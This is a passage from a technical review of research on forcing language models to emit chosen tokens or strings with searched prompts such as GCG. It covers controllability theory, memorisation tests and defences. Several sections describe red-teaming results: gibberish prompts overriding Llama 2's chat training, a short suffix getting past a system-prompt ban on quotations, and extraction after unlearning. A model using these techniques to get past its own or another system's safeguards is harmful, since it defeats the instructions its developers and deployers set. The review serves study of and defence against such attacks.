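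They call a model well trained if, for some threshold θ above zero, every sentence it generates with probability at least θ is meaningful. They infer that such a model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. Nearly every language model can do this, because the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, but the result is of little use. No fixed threshold can cover all meaningful sentences, since at most 1/θ complete sentences can each have probability θ or more.

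Controllability is a stronger property, which requires that every meaningful sentence have a starting token from which the model almost certainly produces that sentence. This is impossible if the user chooses only the starting token, because V starting tokens can lead almost certainly to at most V sentences. Soatto and colleagues also consider users with more control, and their theorems are about a conversation in which the user and the model take turns.

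In their equations each turn is a single token, so the user writes every other token. Suppose the user wants to control the last two tokens, one from the model followed by one from the user. The user can do this if, with the rest of the context unchanged, each token they could type before the model's turn leads the model to write a different token, because the V possible inputs then cover all V outputs. The user types the token that forces the model's next one, then types the final token directly. This is per-token forcing, because the user supplies a new input for each token the model writes.

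Trained models almost certainly fail this condition, since many different words have the same most probable successor, such as a comma. Soatto and colleagues instead assume that every sentence a well-trained model generates has at least one input that leads to it, and that the model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one, where a meaning is a class of sentences that count as equivalent. Formal proofs that certain kinds of output have an input that produces them came only in 2025. The experiments in *Taming AI Bots* test whether models can attribute meaning to sentences, so they provide no evidence about control. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) includes this work among theories that often rely on impractical assumptions.

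The restriction to meaningful text also excludes most of the forcing prompts that search programs find, because they are gibberish. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot predict the reachable set of a model that receives gibberish.

### Reachable sets and k-ε controllability

Bhargava and colleagues drop the restriction. In their framework, the prompt, the imposed context and the target can be any strings of tokens. Each new token comes from either the user or the model, so a user could trivially produce any text by typing it. To exclude this, they count only what the model generates immediately after the prompt and the imposed context, and they assume greedy decoding.

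For an imposed context x, let Rᵏ(x) be the reachable set when the prompt may have at most k tokens. Raising k can only enlarge this set, because every shorter prompt is still allowed. A model would be fully controllable if, with no limit on prompt length, its reachable set contained every possible text in every context. No experiment could check that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version. Given a collection D of pairs (x, y), each consisting of a context and a target, a model is k-ε controllable with respect to D if

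Pr[y is not in Rᵏ(x)] ≤ ε

for a pair drawn at random from D.

The sentence "The kettle boiled over at noon." gives seven such pairs, one for each position. In one pair, the context is "The kettle" and the target is "boiled". If prompts of up to ten tokens can force exactly six of the seven targets, the model is 10-ε controllable on this collection for any ε of at least 1/7, or about 14%. A different sentence could give a different figure for the same model, so ε depends on both the model and the collection.

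A search can miss a prompt that works, so it can overestimate ε but never underestimate it. If a search fails on 3% of the pairs, at most 3% of them have unreachable targets.

### What the searches reached

The experiments used three open models: Llama-7b, from Meta, and Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The imposed contexts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The prompt came before the passage, and the target was the single token after the passage. This is harder than placing the prompt directly before the output, because the passage makes its natural continuation more likely.

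Bhargava and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt with a back-off procedure, which tries prompts of one, two and three tokens with back-generation, then prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens with GCG, and stops at the first success. They ran it on three kinds of target: the token that actually came next in the article, each of the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after the passage, and a token drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

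| Target | Model | Pairs tested | Reached with 10 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
| Model's top 75 tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| Model's top 75 tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
| Model's top 75 tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| Uniformly drawn token | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

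The figures for true next tokens are high partly because a language model often ranks the true token first without an added prompt, and the back-off procedure doesn't exclude these cases. The top-75 test better shows how far a prompt can change the output, since at most one of the 75 tokens in each context can already be first. But it covers only 25 passages for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b, so a few unusually difficult passages could shift the result by several points.

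The table does not reliably rank the models. Llama-7b did better than Falcon-7b on true next tokens but worse on the top 75. Bhargava and colleagues warn that the two families divide text into tokens differently, with vocabularies of about 30,000 tokens for Llama and 65,536 for Falcon, so the same passage is a different test for each. The results also don't show that larger models are harder to force. With 500 pairs, the figure for Falcon-40b has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the figure for Falcon-7b falls within it.

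The uniform test bears most directly on arbitrary text, and the search failed in 330 of its 616 cases. Still, some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

### A token's rank and the length of its prompt

In the uniform test on Falcon-7b, Bhargava and colleagues found almost no relation between a target token's original rank and the length of the prompt that forced it. Among the tokens that the search reached, those near the bottom of the ranking needed prompts about as long as those higher up. A target's original probability also predicted prompt length poorly, except that targets that were already fairly probable never needed a long prompt.

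Rank still matters for the most probable tokens. Prompts reached Falcon-7b's top 75 tokens almost twice as often as uniformly drawn ones. The uniform sample can't show this difference because the top 75 make up only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary, so fewer than one of the 616 targets would be expected to come from them. Almost every target in that sample was very improbable to begin with, so the sample shows only that it hardly matters whether a very improbable token ranks 5,000th or 50,000th.

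One plausible reason is that the original ranking describes the model's response to the passage alone. Adding a prompt can reorder the entire vocabulary, so a token's original rank may be a poor predictor of its rank with the prompt. The comparison also includes only successes, so it omits tokens that need prompts of eleven or more tokens and those that no prompt can force.

In the tests on true next tokens, the share of failures fell by a roughly constant factor with each token added to the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this trend continues past ten tokens. If it does, longer prompts would eventually force nearly every target. Part of the decline may come from repeated attempts, because the program runs again from a new random start at each length.

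### From one position to a hundred

Even a high success rate at each position can leave a low chance of reaching every token of a long text. If positions are independent, Falcon-7b's rate of 97.16% gives a 0.9716¹⁰⁰, or about 6%, chance of reaching all the tokens of a 100-token text, even though the procedure may use a new prompt for every token. With Llama-7b's rate of 98.64%, the chance is about 25%. For the seven tokens of the sentence about the kettle, Falcon-7b's rate gives about 82%. For seven uniformly drawn tokens, at 46.43% each, the chance is about 0.5%.

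Independence is a strong assumption, because hard positions may cluster in certain texts, such as those full of rare names. If all the failures fell in 2.84% of texts, the other 97.16% would have a forcing prompt at every position. If the failures were spread as evenly as possible, every text would contain two or three. The experiments don't show where real texts fall between these extremes, because they tested separate passages. They also used at most 32 tokens of imposed context, whereas the last token of a 100-token text comes after 99. A longer context makes the true next token easier to predict, but it may also weaken the influence of a prompt placed in front of it.

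All these figures allow a separate prompt for each token. One fixed prompt for the whole text can elicit far fewer passages. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens, and there are an estimated 2³⁰⁰ typical passages of 100 tokens, so single prompts of that length can elicit at most about one in 10⁴² of these passages. By comparison, 6% of them have a forcing prompt at every position if failures are independent. Bhargava and colleagues tested only single-token targets and left longer outputs to later work.

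Per-token results could still rule out a whole-text prompt, because if no ten-token prompt can force the token at some position, none can elicit the whole text. But the experiments show only that the search failed to find prompts for some target tokens, not that no such prompts exist.

### Whether the search or the model is to blame

The search may well have missed prompts that work. Each GCG run had 34 rounds with 768 candidates, so it tested about 26,000 prompts, roughly a tenth of what Zou and colleagues allowed for each target. Even so, a run took about two minutes on a high-end processor for the smaller models, which explains why it tested so few. Even the failures with one-token prompts don't prove that no such prompt works, because the procedure checks only the token that gives the target its highest probability.

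Later searches have also had some success with random targets. The best program in *Claudini* brought the loss for random strings close to zero. But those prompts were longer than their targets and didn't have to overcome an imposed passage, so we can't infer from this result how many of Falcon's 330 failures a stronger program would remove.

Experiments with soft prompts separate the two explanations a little further. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, chose random target distributions over the vocabulary and searched for five-position prompts that made a model's next-token distribution match them. A distribution with very low entropy puts almost all its probability on one token, so matching it means forcing a randomly chosen token. On Llama 3.2 1B, soft prompts matched these low-entropy targets with almost no error. Given a suitable input, then, the network and its output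 layer can make at least many random tokens nearly certain.

Hard prompts matched the targets less closely than soft ones. Replacing some of the hard tokens with learned vectors improved the match, and using more vectors improved it further. There may be no string of five tokens that can do what five free vectors can. The search may also have been weak, because at each step it took the token with the best straight-line estimate, without the exact tests that make GCG effective. Wang and colleagues also found that different starting prompts could give very different results, which is typical of searches that get stuck. Their experiments had no Wikipedia passage between the prompt and the output, so the results don't directly explain the failures on Falcon-7b.

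### Tokens that can never rank first

In some models, a few tokens cannot rank first for any input because of how the last step of the network scores tokens. The model turns the input into a final vector h with d entries. It also stores an output vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is w · h. The token with the highest score ranks first.

In two dimensions, the output vectors are points on a plane, and h gives a direction. The top token is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction. Suppose "tea" is at (4, 0), "spoon" at (0, 4) and "stove" at (0, 0). These three points form a triangle, and "kettle", at (1, 1), lies inside it.

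| Final vector h | tea | spoon | stove | kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | **8** | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, 2) | −4 | **8** | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −4 | **0** | −2 |

"Kettle" never gets the highest score, whichever direction h takes. Its vector is a quarter of "tea" plus a quarter of "spoon" plus half of "stove", so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The same holds in any number of dimensions for a token whose output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

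*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such tokens unargmaxable. Greedy decoding can never emit one, so a text that contains one has no whole-text prompt, hard or soft. Changing the prompt between tokens doesn't help, because any prompt affects the next token only through the final vector h.

The problem becomes rarer as the vectors gain coordinates. If "kettle" has a third coordinate of 1 and the other three tokens have 0 there, then h = (0, 0, 1) gives "kettle" a score of 1 and the others 0. Grivas and colleagues report that they would expect no unargmaxable tokens with 10,000 random output vectors of more than about 30 coordinates each. Many models also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. A bias of 1 for "kettle" would let it win in the two-dimensional example when h is close to (0,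 0), so a correct test has to account for biases.

To test a token in a real model, they start with h equal to the token's own output vector, because that direction usually gives it a high score. If another token scores higher, they reflect h across the boundary where the two scores are equal, which puts the tested token ahead of that rival, and try again. Most tokens reach the top score within a few steps. If a token has not after 2,500 steps, they use linear programming, an exact method that either finds a suitable h whose entries are within a generous size limit or proves that none exists.

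None of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, had unargmaxable tokens, and the fast method needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average for these models. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some unargmaxable tokens. Most of these tokens were single characters or came from badly encoded text. Only two were recognisable pieces of words, one of them a capitalised fragment of the Russian for "preliminary", and the models could spell those words with other tokens.

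Grivas and colleagues did not test Falcon or Llama, but these models' final vectors have thousands of entries, so unargmaxable tokens are very unlikely to make up more than half of a uniform sample. A token that passes the test may still be impossible to force, because the test shows only that some h would rank it first. A forcing prompt has to make the network compute such an h from actual tokens in the given context.

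### Glitch tokens

Some tokens may be hard to force because they rarely appear in the model's training text. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and a string that was common enough to get its own token may be nearly absent from the text used for training. A model may fail to repeat one of these "glitch tokens" when asked, even if the prompt quotes it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Rumbelow and Watkins discussed in a 2023 blog post. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) covers how to detect under-trained tokens automatically.

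Copying can fail when a token rarely appears in the training input, because its input vector stays close to its random starting value and the network has little chance to learn what the vector stands for. Training also affects the token's output vector. Whenever a token is not the correct answer, training moves its output vector slightly away from the current h, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. A token that is almost never correct therefore ends up with low scores for the kinds of h that ordinary text produces.

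A token of this kind is not necessarily unargmaxable. An unusual prompt might produce an unusual h that gives the token a high score, even though a plain request to repeat it fails. Glitch tokens probably account for some of the failures in the uniform test, since uniform sampling picks each of them as often as any common word. Nobody has reported how many of the 330 failed targets were under-trained, and explaining most of the failures this way would require a very large number of under-trained tokens.

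### A bound on one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt can make self-attention output. Self-attention is the part of a language model that passes information between positions. An attention layer computes a value vector from each token. At each position, it outputs a weighted average of the visible tokens' value vectors, with every weight positive. Bhargava and colleagues ask whether k prompt tokens can make the layer output a chosen vector y at a position in the imposed context.

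Let a be the total weight on the prompt tokens and g the total weight on the imposed tokens. Let r be the weighted average of the prompt tokens' value vectors, and c the output the layer would give with no prompt at all. The output with the prompt is then

(a·r + g·c) / (a + g).

The proof splits r and c into a part that points along y and a part at right angles to it. If the output is to equal y, the parts at right angles must cancel, so a times the length of r's part must equal g times the length of c's part. The prompt can only do so much cancelling, because both a and r have upper limits:

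- The value vectors of the prompt tokens are no longer than σᵥMᵤ. Here Mᵤ is the greatest length allowed for a prompt token's input vector, and σᵥ is the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector (its largest singular value).
- The weight on each prompt token is at most e^α, where α = σ_q σ_k Mᵤ Mₓ / √d_k. The factors σ_q and σ_k are the corresponding stretches of the query and key matrices, which determine the weights. Mₓ is the greatest length of an imposed token's vector, and d_k is the number of entries in a key vector.

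With k prompt tokens, a is at most k·e^α. The self-attention control theorem follows: if c⊥ is the part of c at right angles to y, then no prompt of k tokens can produce y whenever

length of c⊥ > k · e^α · σᵥMᵤ / g.

For example, suppose g = 20, e^α = 5, σᵥMᵤ = 1 and c⊥ has length 1. The right-hand side is k/4, so prompts of one, two or three tokens are too short. With three tokens, the imposed context contributes at least 20/35 of a unit in the unwanted direction, and the prompt can cancel at most 15/35. At four tokens the two sides are equal, and the theorem no longer excludes the output. A four-token prompt may still fail, though, because real tokens may not provide the right vectors.

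The bound grows in proportion to k, so the theorem excludes fewer outputs when the prompt is longer. A larger g lowers the bound and excludes more outputs, because the prompt has less influence when the imposed tokens carry more weight. Bhargava and colleagues comment that a larger g may make outputs easier to reach, which is the opposite of what their inequality implies. Since g is a sum of positive terms, one for each imposed token, the inequality gives some support to the worry about longer contexts.

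In practice the theorem may rule out very little, because it assumes the worst case, in which every prompt token gets the largest possible weight. That weight grows exponentially with α and is about 22,000 when α is 10, which makes the bound so high that few outputs exceed it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can overestimate what a prompt can reach.

The theorem also does not extend to the next token of a full model. It treats the vectors of the imposed tokens as fixed, but from the second layer on, the prompt has already altered them. It also doesn't cover the other operations the network applies between attention layers, or the adding of each layer's input back to its output. Finally, it is about producing an exact vector at every imposed position, whereas a forced token only has to get the highest score at the last one. The theorem therefore can't show that any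 of the 330 failed targets is unreachable.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the k-ε experiments on newer models, or of the failed cases with a stronger search, so the percentages in the table still describe models from 2023 and one search procedure. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of control theory and language models, restates the definition and the attention bound.

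In the closest recent work, Cheng and colleagues estimate reachable sets for newer language models and image generators, but the outputs they study are properties such as the length or formality of a reply, rather than next tokens. They draw prompts at random from a chosen distribution and record which outcomes occur. If there are N possible outcomes, they need at least N samples, and at least ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p), to have confidence 1 − δ of observing every outcome whose probability is p or more. For ten outcomes, p = 1% and δ = 5%, they need 528 samples.

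Unlike a search, this method gives a guarantee when an outcome does not appear, but only for outcomes that randomly drawn prompts produce with probability p or more. A sample of 528 prompts would almost always miss a forcing prompt that turns up once in a million random strings, while GCG might find it by following the gradient. Cheng and colleagues report that models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results vary greatly with the model and the task. Their finding is about randomly drawn prompts, so a directed search could still have a high success rate.

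## 2024: from one forced token to an exact string

In 2024, two groups searched for fixed prompts that make a model produce a whole string rather than a single token. One group used 256 prompt tokens to force a random 15-digit number. The other found that adding two tokens to an ordinary request could elicit an entire famous quotation. Much of the difference in the number of tokens is because the quotation, unlike the number, was common on the internet. The rest comes from how each group searched and what it counted as part of the prompt.

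### Why a string is harder to force than a token

To force a string, one prompt has to make the right token the most likely at every position, and each change to the prompt affects all the positions at once. If one prompt in 100 forced the right token at any given position, and the positions were independent, only one prompt in 10³⁰ would force a 15-token string.

GCG does better than random guessing because its loss, summed over the positions, gives credit for partial progress. A swap that makes the fifth token much more likely can survive even if it makes the second token less likely. The sum can therefore lead the search away from a prompt that already works. Suppose the target is "kettle boiled":

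| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "kettle" | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "boiled" after "kettle" | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Probability of "whistled" after "kettle" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Loss | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Greedy output | kettle boiled | kettle whistled |

GCG chooses prompt B because it has the lower loss, even though it gets the second token wrong. A search for an exact string should therefore check the greedy output as it goes and stop at the first match, even if the loss could still fall.

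### Forcing a 15-digit number

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (2024), Geiping, Shu and colleagues chose random digits as a harmless target that a chat model would almost never produce unprompted. Their main model was Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to answer in conversation and to refuse harmful requests. The imposed context consisted of the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's and standing instructions from Meta, which made the model refuse even many harmless requests. They then used GCG to search for 256 tokens to serve as the user's message.

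They usually allowed only tokens made of ASCII characters, which are unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. One reason is that the search produces a sequence of tokens, but a user enters it as text. The tokenizer may split that text into different tokens, which may not force anything. Restricting the search to ASCII makes this less common.

To measure success, they sampled 50 answers and averaged how much of the target appeared in each as an unbroken string. A score of 31% could mean that 31% of the answers contained the whole number, or that every answer contained about a third of it. A score of 100% means that all 50 answers contained the whole number. That is a stricter test than greedy decoding, because a prompt that gave the number a probability below 94% would pass less than 5% of the time. But an answer can score 100% even if more text follows the target, as happened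 in other tests with the same measure.

The ASCII prompt scored 100%, and so did a similar prompt for the 70-billion-parameter version of the model. Geiping and colleagues also give examples for smaller sets of tokens:

| Tokens allowed in the prompt | Size of the set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 100% |
| Single characters | 94 | 31.05% |

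Eight single characters can form about 6 × 10¹⁵ strings, so their low score doesn't come from a shortage of prompts. Either the model responds to these strings in too few different ways, or GCG failed to find a good one.

A 256-token prompt is very long for this task. Fifteen random digits carry about 50 bits and an ASCII token carries up to 14.6 bits, so by counting alone four tokens could be enough. Llama 2 uses one token per digit, so the prompt could fit the whole number 17 times. The test is good evidence that a meaningless string can override a model's training to answer in conversation, but not that a short prompt can control a longer output.

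In another experiment, they limited the prompt to the 700 tokens that represent Chinese characters and put it after a request to translate it. GCG still found prompts that made the model answer with a chosen web address, including an address that was new to the model. Since the prompt contained no Latin letters, the model couldn't have copied the address from it.

### Longer numbers and longer prompts

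Geiping and colleagues then varied the lengths of the number and the prompt, presumably on the same 7B model, and plotted the success score for each combination in a grid. They expected the required number of prompt tokens to rise in proportion to the number of digits. The grid broadly supports this, since longer numbers were harder to force and needed longer prompts. The researchers add that the required prompt may grow faster than the target, but that GCG's randomness makes the exact relationship hard to establish.

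The difference would matter for long texts, because the prompt and the output have to share the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that 16 digits needed 64 prompt tokens. If the prompt grew in proportion to the target, it would always be four times as long, and Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens could hold a target of at most 819 tokens. If the prompt grew with the square of the target's length, the longest possible target would be 126 tokens.

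Faster growth would probably reflect a weakness of GCG rather than a lack of short prompts. The ASCII set includes digits, so a prompt can quote a number and ask for it back. If the model obeys such requests, the shortest prompt for n digits is at most n tokens plus a fixed number for the instruction. GCG starts from an arbitrary string and may never find such a prompt. Geiping and colleagues say the result depends strongly on the search method and suggest repeating the test with others.

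### A theorem about prompt length

Geiping and colleagues present the grid as support for a theorem from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. The theorem concerns kinds of behaviour rather than exact strings. Every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for some trait, such as agreeableness, and a prompt is judged by the expected score of the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues treat the model's probability distribution P over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

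P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

They make three assumptions:

- The weight α of the bad component is greater than zero.
- After any prompt, the expected score under P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average in natural logarithms.

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the theorem depends mainly on the last two assumptions. A prompt changes the weights of the components by Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

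α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

If s is typical of P₋, each sentence in it multiplies these odds by roughly e^β. A few sentences can therefore outweigh a tiny α, after which the model behaves almost exactly like P₋. The theorem states that some prompt of

(1/β) · (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences brings the expected score below γ + ε.

From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives two sentences in the easiest case and seven in the hardest, where the bad component has a weight of about one in ten trillion. Nobody can extract the real components from a trained model, so the estimates rely on a copy of the model fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. When they gave Llama 2 13B Chat sentences written by this copy, the chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, in line with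 their estimates.

A second theorem, with stronger assumptions, covers a model with standing instructions. The prompt length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. For agreeableness, the estimates imply about 1.5 extra sentences of prompt for each sentence of instructions, plus a smaller term. In the experiment, Llama's default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

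We can try to apply the main theorem to an exact string y by defining the behaviour as "the next sentence is y". The bad component must then produce y after any prompt, so text drawn from it is y repeated, and the prompt that the theorem constructs is several copies of y. The number of copies depends mostly on ln(1/α)/β. Both ln(1/α) and β are likely to grow with the length of y, so the number of copies would stay roughly constant and the prompt's length would be roughly proportional to the target's. This fits the hypothesis of Geiping and colleagues, but only with a prompt that quotes the target. The result also depends on the model containing a component devoted to repeating y, which nobody has shown.

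The grid therefore does little to confirm the theorem. The theorem and a successful search each give a length at which some prompt works, but shorter prompts may also work, so a mismatch between the two lengths wouldn't refute either. Geiping and colleagues also did not estimate α or β for their numbers. Even if the prompt did grow faster than the target, that would be compatible with the theorem.

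### Finding the shortest prompt with MiniPrompt

For Schwarzschild and colleagues, the length of the shortest prompt is the quantity of interest, because their adversarial compression ratio divides the target's length by it. GCG works at a fixed length, so they wrapped it in a second search over lengths, called MiniPrompt:

1. Start with five random tokens and run GCG for up to 200 rounds, stopping as soon as greedy decoding gives exactly the target.
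2. If GCG succeeds, make the prompt one token shorter and start again from new random tokens.
3. If GCG fails, make the prompt five tokens longer, allow 20% more rounds and start again.
4. Stop when the next length to try is at least as long as one that worked, or no longer than one that failed. Report the shortest prompt that worked.

Suppose the target is a 24-token quotation, and GCG fails with five prompt tokens, succeeds with ten and then nine, and fails with eight. The next length would be 13, which is longer than nine, so the search stops. The ratio is 24/9, or about 2.7. If GCG had instead succeeded with five and four tokens but failed with three, the ratio would have been 24/4, or 6.

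MiniPrompt doesn't retry a length that failed, so a single unlucky run can end this search too early. The true ratio may therefore be higher than the reported one, but it can't be lower. On models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the search takes a few minutes for an easily compressed text and up to about ten hours for a difficult one.

### Quotations, encyclopedia sentences and unseen text

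The main tests used Pythia 1.4B, whose training data is public. For 100 famous quotations, chosen because they should be easy, the average ratio was 1.17, but only 47% had a ratio above 1, the threshold for memorisation. Larger Pythia models had higher ratios, and more of the quotations passed.

The average ratio for sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data was between the averages for quotations and for news. The few of these that passed were often stock sentences, such as one describing a building as a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. No random string of 3 to 17 tokens passed, and neither did any sentence from Associated Press articles from November 2023, which were newer than the model.

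### Whether a short prompt proves memorisation

Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that if a prompt shorter than a text can make a model produce it, the text must be stored somehow in the model's weights. The information missing from the prompt does have to come from the weights, but the weights also contain general knowledge of language, which makes some text easy to predict even if the model never saw it in training. The sentence about the apartment building could be an example, since many articles about buildings follow the same pattern and a prompt might only need to supply the name.

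At the earlier rates of 15.6 bits for a prompt token and 3 bits for a token of ordinary prose, the counting argument allows a ratio of up to about 5 even for unseen prose. In the worked example, the 24-token quotation would carry 72 bits for a model that had not memorised it. A nine-token prompt carries up to 140 bits, more than enough to specify the quotation, so by this reasoning its ratio of 2.7 is not good evidence of memorisation. A four-token prompt, with a ratio of 6, is good evidence, because it carries at most 62 bits and so at most about one in 800 sentences of this kind could have a prompt that short by chance.

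The threshold of 1 has to rest on experiments instead. The best support for it is that the same search succeeded on nearly half of the quotations but on none of the news sentences. Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with random swaps, in case gradients were more informative for some kinds of text. Random search did slightly worse but gave the same pattern. They also included both short and long targets, since a long text can reach a higher ratio than a short one.

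Schwarzschild and colleagues' test with paraphrases is harder to interpret. They had ChatGPT reword the 100 quotations, which lowered the average ratio to 0.68 and the share above 1 from 47% to 11%. They conclude that the ratio measures memory of exact wording rather than of ideas. The drop supports this, but 11% is still well above the zero they found for news. Some paraphrases may have kept long stretches of the original or matched a version already in circulation. If not, some texts that the model was never trained on still pass the test.

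A better search would make the problem worse, because it would find shorter prompts for unseen text too. In 2026, a search under a looser standard of success found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark about basketball, which suggests that this has begun. Any threshold should therefore be checked against unseen text with the same search and model.

Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for stricter thresholds. One requires a higher ratio than an ordinary compression program achieves. Far fewer texts count as memorised when that program is SMAZ, which is designed for short English strings. Another compares the ratio with how well a language model that was not trained on the text could compress it. The 72 bits in the example stand for such a comparison. It addresses the objection about predictable text most directly, but it requires a capable model whose training data certainly did not include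 the text.

Even a high ratio does not show that the text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues point out that by definition a model can only have memorised text that its training data contained, at least as a near-duplicate. Schwarzschild and colleagues use a definition with the same condition, so someone has to establish it separately. They acknowledge that this is difficult when it depends on a company's honesty about its data. A low ratio is also inconclusive because, as Cooper and colleagues note, a model can encode a text that no prompt reliably elicits.

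### Texts that survive a ban

The compression ratio has a clear advantage over the more common test when a developer has tried to stop a model from reciting a text. The common test gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it continues correctly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* refines this test by measuring the probability of the exact continuation. The test needs no search, and the prompt contains only the text's opening. But an instruction to refuse can make the model fail the test without removing anything from its weights.

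Schwarzschild and colleagues demonstrate this with Llama 2 7B Chat. They kept the request "Give me a famous quote" fixed and searched for tokens to add to it. Two added tokens were enough to elicit one complete quotation. When they banned famous quotations in the system prompt, the model refused the request with those two tokens, but a new search found a similarly short addition that elicited the quotation again.

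For five quotations, the average ratio was 6.54 in one condition and 4.74 in the other. The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to the ban, but both are far above 1. They aren't comparable with the Pythia figures, though, because they leave out the fixed request, which contributes much to eliciting the quotation. If the model knew 4,000 famous quotations, choosing one of them would take only 12 bits, and a single Llama 2 token carries up to 15.

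Attempts to remove text by further training gave similar results. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it in reverse on 5% of them. After 16 steps of this "unlearning", the model could not complete any of the targeted answers exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers could still elicit a considerable share of them. This is cleaner evidence than the famous quotations, because the model could hardly have learned about fictional authors anywhere else. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget Harry Potter, and found that nearly as much text from the books was compressible as before that training.

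### Later uses of the ratio

Later work has mostly adopted the ratio or placed it among other measures. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes it as a practical way to check compliance with rules on data use and to find possible privacy violations. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applies it only to texts already classed as memorised, to measure how firmly a model has memorised them. This avoids the threshold problem, because the ratio isn't used to decide whether a text is memorised. In most of the model families tested, the ratio changed steadily with size up to 7 billion parameters, but even large models reached limits. The paper concludes that scale doesn't reliably predict the depth of memorisation.

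Cooper and colleagues treat prompt search as one of several extraction procedures, each of which scores every prompt it tries and combines the scores into a single result. A procedure that tries a hundred thousand prompts and keeps the best has far more chances to succeed by luck than one that tries only the text's own opening, which helps explain why the ratio needs a comparison with unseen text.

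Legal writing also uses the comparison with compression. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that a text can be extracted only because the model has already memorised it, so extraction can serve as evidence of memorisation. The article accepts that training a model is not literally like making a ZIP file, but argues that compression helps explain why some training data is easier to recover than other data. This is a sound account of memorised text, but it does not explain how to recognise such text when the prompt may have supplied much of the information.

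### Training a model to resist the search

Researchers have also tried to make forcing prompts harder to find. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) train a model to predict its input tokens as well as the next tokens. The model first predicts the next tokens as usual. The training program then calculates the gradient of the loss at each input position, the same quantity that GCG uses, and passes it through the model's output layer as if it were a final vector, which gives a set of probabilities for the input token. Training penalises the model when the true token gets a low probability, and this penalty has twice the weight of the ordinary loss.

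In the variant that was best at recovering input tokens, the program subtracts the gradient from the token's own input vector before this step. It recovered 22.5% of the missing input tokens in a test, compared with 20.9% for an ordinary model. The gain may be small because the training task is too easy, since including the token's own vector in the calculation partly gives away the answer. GCG's success rate fell from 95.9% on the ordinary model to 82.8% on this variant. Success depends on how many tokens match between the model's responses to the original prompt and to the one GCG found, so it does not require an exact string.

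Another variant has to predict hidden input tokens from the gradient alone. GCG succeeded only 0.8% of the time against this model. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, got the same result and said it needs deeper investigation. The training may have made the gradient misleading for GCG without removing the forcing prompts. Their version of GCG also stopped after ten rounds without improvement, so a misleading gradient could have ended the search early. A gradient-free search could test this explanation, but they tried only GCG.

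The models were also tiny, with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and were trained on simple children's stories. The variant with the 82.8% success rate predicted ordinary text slightly less well than the ordinary model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.08 compared with 4.83. The variant with the 0.8% success rate had a perplexity of 5.79. Gabrielli and colleagues leave tests on models with a billion or more parameters to future work.

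## 2023 to 2026: one trigger for many contexts and many targets

A prompt that forces a string in one context often fails when the surrounding text changes. A universal trigger is meant to work even in contexts that weren't used to find it. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used such triggers mostly to change labels and short answers. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers found triggers that force whole sentences. Some always produce the same sentence, while others make the model repeat a passage from its input, so one trigger can force many targets.

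### Training on a sample of contexts

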